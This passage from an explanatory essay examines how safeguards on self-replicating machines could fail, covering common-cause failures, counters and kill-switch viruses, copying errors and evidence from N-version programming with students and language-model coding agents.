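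Codes protect only the blueprint, but the machinery that reads it can also deteriorate. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) compares probes to living cells, where ribosomes make proteins, including those in new ribosomes. If ribosomes work accurately enough, the error rate settles at a steady level. Below a critical accuracy, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until protein production collapses, a failure called an error catastrophe.

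Suppose each generation's failure rate is one in a million plus some multiple of its parent's rate. If the multiple is 0.5, the rate settles at two in a million. If it is 1.1, the rate reaches about 14% after 100 generations, and six safeguards then give very little protection. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that error correction removes the danger of such a catastrophe. That is true for errors in the blueprint but not for physical defects in the tools that read it.

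### Supplies that the machines cannot make

A machine that depends on something it cannot make or find has a safeguard outside its own blueprint. Ellery and Eiben propose two such safeguards for self-copying machines on the Moon. Sodium and chlorine are scarce there, so people on Earth could stop all copying by withholding salt, which the machines need to make glass, magnets and silicone. A central depot at the lunar south pole would control the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid ores.

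This protection does not weaken over generations. A machine with an altered blueprint still needs salt, and so do its descendants, unless the alteration happens to give them another way to make all those materials. But Ellery and Eiben warn that central depots become bottlenecks as the population grows, and the salt safeguard would not work on Mars. Neither approach would work for interstellar probes, which have to find everything they need at the next star.

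Marinko describes an alternative for interstellar travel in which a factory ship moves from star to star and builds probes that cannot copy themselves. The ship carries the parts it cannot make, so with parts for 1,000 probes it can build no more than 1,000, however many copying errors it makes. This removes the risk of unlimited growth but gives up most of the benefit of self-replication.

### A counter that runs out

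The body has its own counter for cell divisions. Chromosome ends, or telomeres, shorten as a human cell divides, which usually stops it after roughly 50 divisions, the Hayflick limit. According to Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, 85 to 90% of human tumours have active telomerase, which lets them get around this limit.

Ellery proposes a similar counter for machines. The blueprint is stored in magnetic core memory, a grid of tiny magnetised rings like those in the Apollo guidance computer, with a tail of blank memory cells attached. Before copying itself, a machine removes one cell from its tail, and its offspring get the shortened tail. When the tail has no cells left, copying stops. Ellery prefers removing a physical part to changing a stored number because removal is more robust.

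The counter makes escapes less likely by limiting both the number of machines and the number of generations over which failures accumulate. If it stops copying after 13 generations, there are only 1.6 million machines, and two further inherited safeguards, each with a failure rate of one in a million, would leave about 0.0003 expected escapes. But the counter can fail too, and at the same rate, one or two of the 1.6 million machines would have a broken counter.

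Ellery notes that the tail, which counts generations, is enough if each machine makes one copy per generation, but a machine that makes two with equally long tails needs another counter, such as a toggle switch, to stop it after the second. If this offspring counter jams, the machine can keep building copies without shortening its tail again, so a single fault defeats the generation limit. Ellery compares this to the faulty control of telomerase in cancer and concludes that counting mechanisms are open to "cancerous runaway".

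One remedy is to make only one copy per generation, which needs no offspring counter but takes 20 or 21 generations to reach the same population. Ellery instead recommends several layers of protection, with a computer virus as the last. The virus would stay in the machine's memory until the machine started on a third offspring, then rewrite the connections in its neural networks so that they could only reproduce their own settings. Ellery considered setting every connection to zero, but metal filaments sometimes grow between electronic parts and might reconnect the circuits. Because the virus's trigger also relies on the offspring count, a fault in that count could disable both safeguards at once.

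## What happens when the safeguards do not fail independently?

A jammed offspring counter that disables both Ellery's generation limit and his virus is what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one event or design fault defeats several safeguards at once. The formula *N* × *p*ᵏ does not account for such failures, because it multiplies the safeguards' separate chances of failing.

### The share of failures that strike everything

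Reliability engineers have a simple way to put common causes back in. The beta factor, *β*, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting its whole group. If a safeguard fails with probability *p*, then *β* × *p* of that is shared and the rest is its own. The chance that all *k* safeguards fail in the same copy is

((1 − *β*) × *p*)ᵏ + *β* × *p*

Adding safeguards shrinks the first term but does not change the second, which does not contain *k*. If 1% of failures disable all the safeguards at once and *p* is one in a million, the second term is 10⁻⁸, which gives about 10²² escapes among 10³⁰ copies.

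| Safeguards | Expected escapes, independent failures | Expected escapes, 1% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10¹⁸ | 10²² |
| 4 | 1 million | 10²² |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 10²² |
| 12 | 10⁻⁴² | 10²² |

With these numbers, keeping the risk at one in a million would mean building no more than 100 machines.

The 1% is an assumption, but estimates from nuclear power plants are about that size. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses records from American plants for 1997 to 2015 to estimate that when a plant has two redundant components, such as pumps or valves, about 2% of failure events disable both. With three components, about 0.5% of events disable all three, and with four, 0.25% disable all four.

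The share of failures that disable the whole group falls as the group grows, which the beta factor ignores. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, explains that the beta-factor model assumes a common cause always disables the entire group, and that plant operators have mostly replaced it with models that also count partial failures. A falling share would make the machines only a little safer. Suppose it halved with every extra safeguard, as it does between three components and four. Six safeguards would still allow about 6 × 10²⁰ escapes, and bringing the risk down to one in a million would take about 95 safeguards.

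Using different designs for different safeguards helps only if they share no weak part. The handbook describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah plant in which the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. Physical separation seems to help more. A preliminary review found that only about 10% of 341 common-cause events in the regulator's database from 1989 to 2021 involved similar components in different reactor units. Safeguards inside one small machine cannot be far apart, and they go through the same radiation, heat and wear.

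In the extreme case, every machine has the same design flaw, so the machines do not fail independently of one another either. Suppose the designers are 99.9% sure that no single flaw defeats all the safeguards. The expected number of escapes from such a flaw is 0.001 × 10³⁰, or 10²⁷, but the actual number would be either zero, with 99.9% probability, or all 10³⁰, with 0.1% probability. Adding more safeguards with the same flaw or building fewer machines would not change the 0.1%.

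### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software gives the cleanest test of independence, because programs do not wear out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study, points out that redundant hardware works well because its components wear out independently, but that design faults are not necessarily independent.

N-version programming was an attempt to get the same benefit for software. Several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had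 to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together. If failures were independent, the chance of that happening even once in a million tests would be less than one in a trillion.

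About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the students had not copied them from each other. These common faults all involved programs from both universities. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

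Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that its programmers had not followed a rigorous process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that proper development would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, they removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

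In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults misses the point, because programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input and defeat a majority vote. Avizienis's team had not published a statistical test of independence. The reply's best evidence is the NASA experiment, which one of the critics had worked on. It used 20 programs from four universities, developed by methods close to those the critics recommended, and led to the same conclusion.

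I think the reply is right about independence, but that doesn't settle whether redundancy is worth having. Knight and Leveson never said redundancy was useless, and it helped in their own experiment. A single version failed about 700 times per million tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the vote would have failed about once per million tests.

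### Versions written by language models

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, so researchers have repeated the experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five AI coding systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

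| Per million tests | 1986, students | 2026, AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The AI programs were better on average, but voting improved them only threefold, compared with about 17-fold for the students' programs. Most of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

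Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the others averaged about 416 failures, so nearly all the groups that failed must have had the shared mistake in at least two of their three programs. The second term of the beta-factor formula represents this kind of shared failure.

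Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same on a wider range of tasks, using 12 mostly small or older models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the expected gain. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, which is worrying because safeguards mostly have to work in unusual conditions.

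A self-copying machine could refuse to copy itself whenever its control programs disagree, instead of following the majority. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that similarly turns the signals red whenever its two separately written control programs disagree. The copying machine would stop for any fault that only one of its programs had, but it would still go wrong when all of them made the same mistake.

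Testing could not confirm that the safeguards were independent enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failure rates are extremely low. If two safeguards each fail once in a million copies and are independent, they fail together once in a trillion copies, so engineers would have to test trillions of copies to check this. A billion copies without a joint failure would show only that the joint rate is probably below about three in a billion, which is still far too high for 10³⁰ machines.

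### Faulty arms that build faulty arms

Some shared failures would not change the blueprint. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix, who pointed out that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared this to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. In his example, a defect in a lever arm does not break the arm but reliably reappears in every lever arm it helps make.

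A checksum cannot detect this, because the blueprint is still perfect. Inspecting the finished parts is better, but the machine also builds its own measuring tools. If its ruler is 1% too long, it will accept parts that are 1% too long, including the next ruler. To stop passing on the error, the machine has to compare its work with something that none of its ancestors made, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom.

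Age also causes physical defects, and it affects every part at once. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) lists what would happen to a probe over a voyage of tens of thousands of years. Radiation damages its materials, solder joints slowly change, and tin and zinc grow fine metal whiskers. The repair systems age too, and engineers have almost no data on machines older than about 50 years. Marinko writes that probes must replicate faster than they degrade.

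### Breakdown or escape?

Accumulating defects need not lead to an escape. Axel Kowald, who studies ageing, argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that they would make probes die out. In his model, each generation works 5% less well than the one before, so quality after *n* generations is 0.95ⁿ. Copying takes 500 years at first, slows as quality falls, and stops below 10% quality.

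That happens after 45 generations. With stars 5 light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home, in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across. Travelling at 1% of the speed of light, with no changes to their software, they take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100.

Kowald calls this a toy model, and the 5% is only an illustration. He accepts that engineers could build probes that avoid the decline, as living cells do, but thinks that none would bother. Higher precision makes copying slower, and builders who live for a few centuries, or even a few thousand years, gain little from probes that reach distant stars long after they are dead. This is the weak point if he wants to explain why we see no probes, because it has to be true of every civilisation, since a single exception could fill the galaxy.

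The model also gives every probe in a generation the same quality. If quality varied, the better probes would copy themselves sooner, since a copy takes 850 years at 60% quality and about 1,060 at 50%. That would slow the decline, but it could stop the decline only if some copies were as good as their parents.

An escape requires the safeguards to fail while the copying machinery still works. Freitas and Merkle, again quoting Yudkowsky, give a reason to think this is unlikely. Living things evolved through small random changes, so many small changes to them still produce something that works. Engineers design in large jumps and use precise parts that break easily, so a random error in a designed machine would rarely produce a working variant, let alone a better one.

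I find this convincing as an argument against machines evolving new abilities, but an escape requires only that something breaks, and random errors easily break things. Most tumour suppressor genes also fail through simple damage. The risk depends on whether a safeguard can break without also breaking the copying machinery. If only one in 1,000 of the faults that disable a safeguard left the machine able to copy, each safeguard would effectively fail once in a billion copies, and four independent safeguards would protect as well as six otherwise would. If the safeguards fail from a shared cause, the same precaution helps much less, reducing escapes from 10²² to 10¹⁹.

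### Lines that copy faster

A machine that has lost one safeguard is still under control, but it may leave more descendants, as a half-altered clone does in a tissue. Suppose the loss lets it make 10% more copies in each generation. After 100 generations, its line is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as large as it would otherwise have been. (A line that copies itself 10% faster, instead of making 10% more copies, ends up only about 1,000 times as large.)

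Most losses happen after the first generation, so the lineages they start have less time to grow. With a one-in-a-million chance of loss per copy and no repair, all the losses together raise the share of machines without that safeguard after 100 generations from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8. With six safeguards, the expected number of escapes rises about 1,400-fold, from a million to 1.4 billion. One more independent safeguard would more than cancel this rise, because under these conditions each one cuts the number 10,000-fold.

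Losing a safeguard that directly limits the number of offspring is more dangerous. If machines normally double in number each generation but triple without the limit, the first machine without it would probably appear at about the 20th doubling, when there are about a million machines. Its descendants would outnumber all the others about 34 generations later. Designers could avoid this by building the limit into a part that the machine needs for copying, so that a machine that loses the limit can no longer copy itself.

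### What machines can have that cells lack

The comparison with cancer works best when failures pass to descendants and when a partial failure makes a lineage grow faster. A single cause can also weaken several safeguards in a cell. An inherited fault in DNA copying raises the rate of every later mutation needed for cancer, much as a faulty controller could weaken every safeguard it runs.

The analogy between cells and self-replicating machines works less well for copying errors. A cell can check a new strand of DNA only against the strand it was copied from, and once both carry the error, no enzyme can recognise it. A machine has the advantage that it can carry a checksum of the original design, so the hundredth generation can check its blueprint against the first. But any design fault in the program that makes this check is present in every machine.

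Cells have their own advantage, because natural selection has tested their defences over millions of years. Each cancer that got past those defences died with its host, apart from a few that can spread between animals. Designers of self-copying machines could not learn from escapes in this way, because an escaped machine would keep copying itself.
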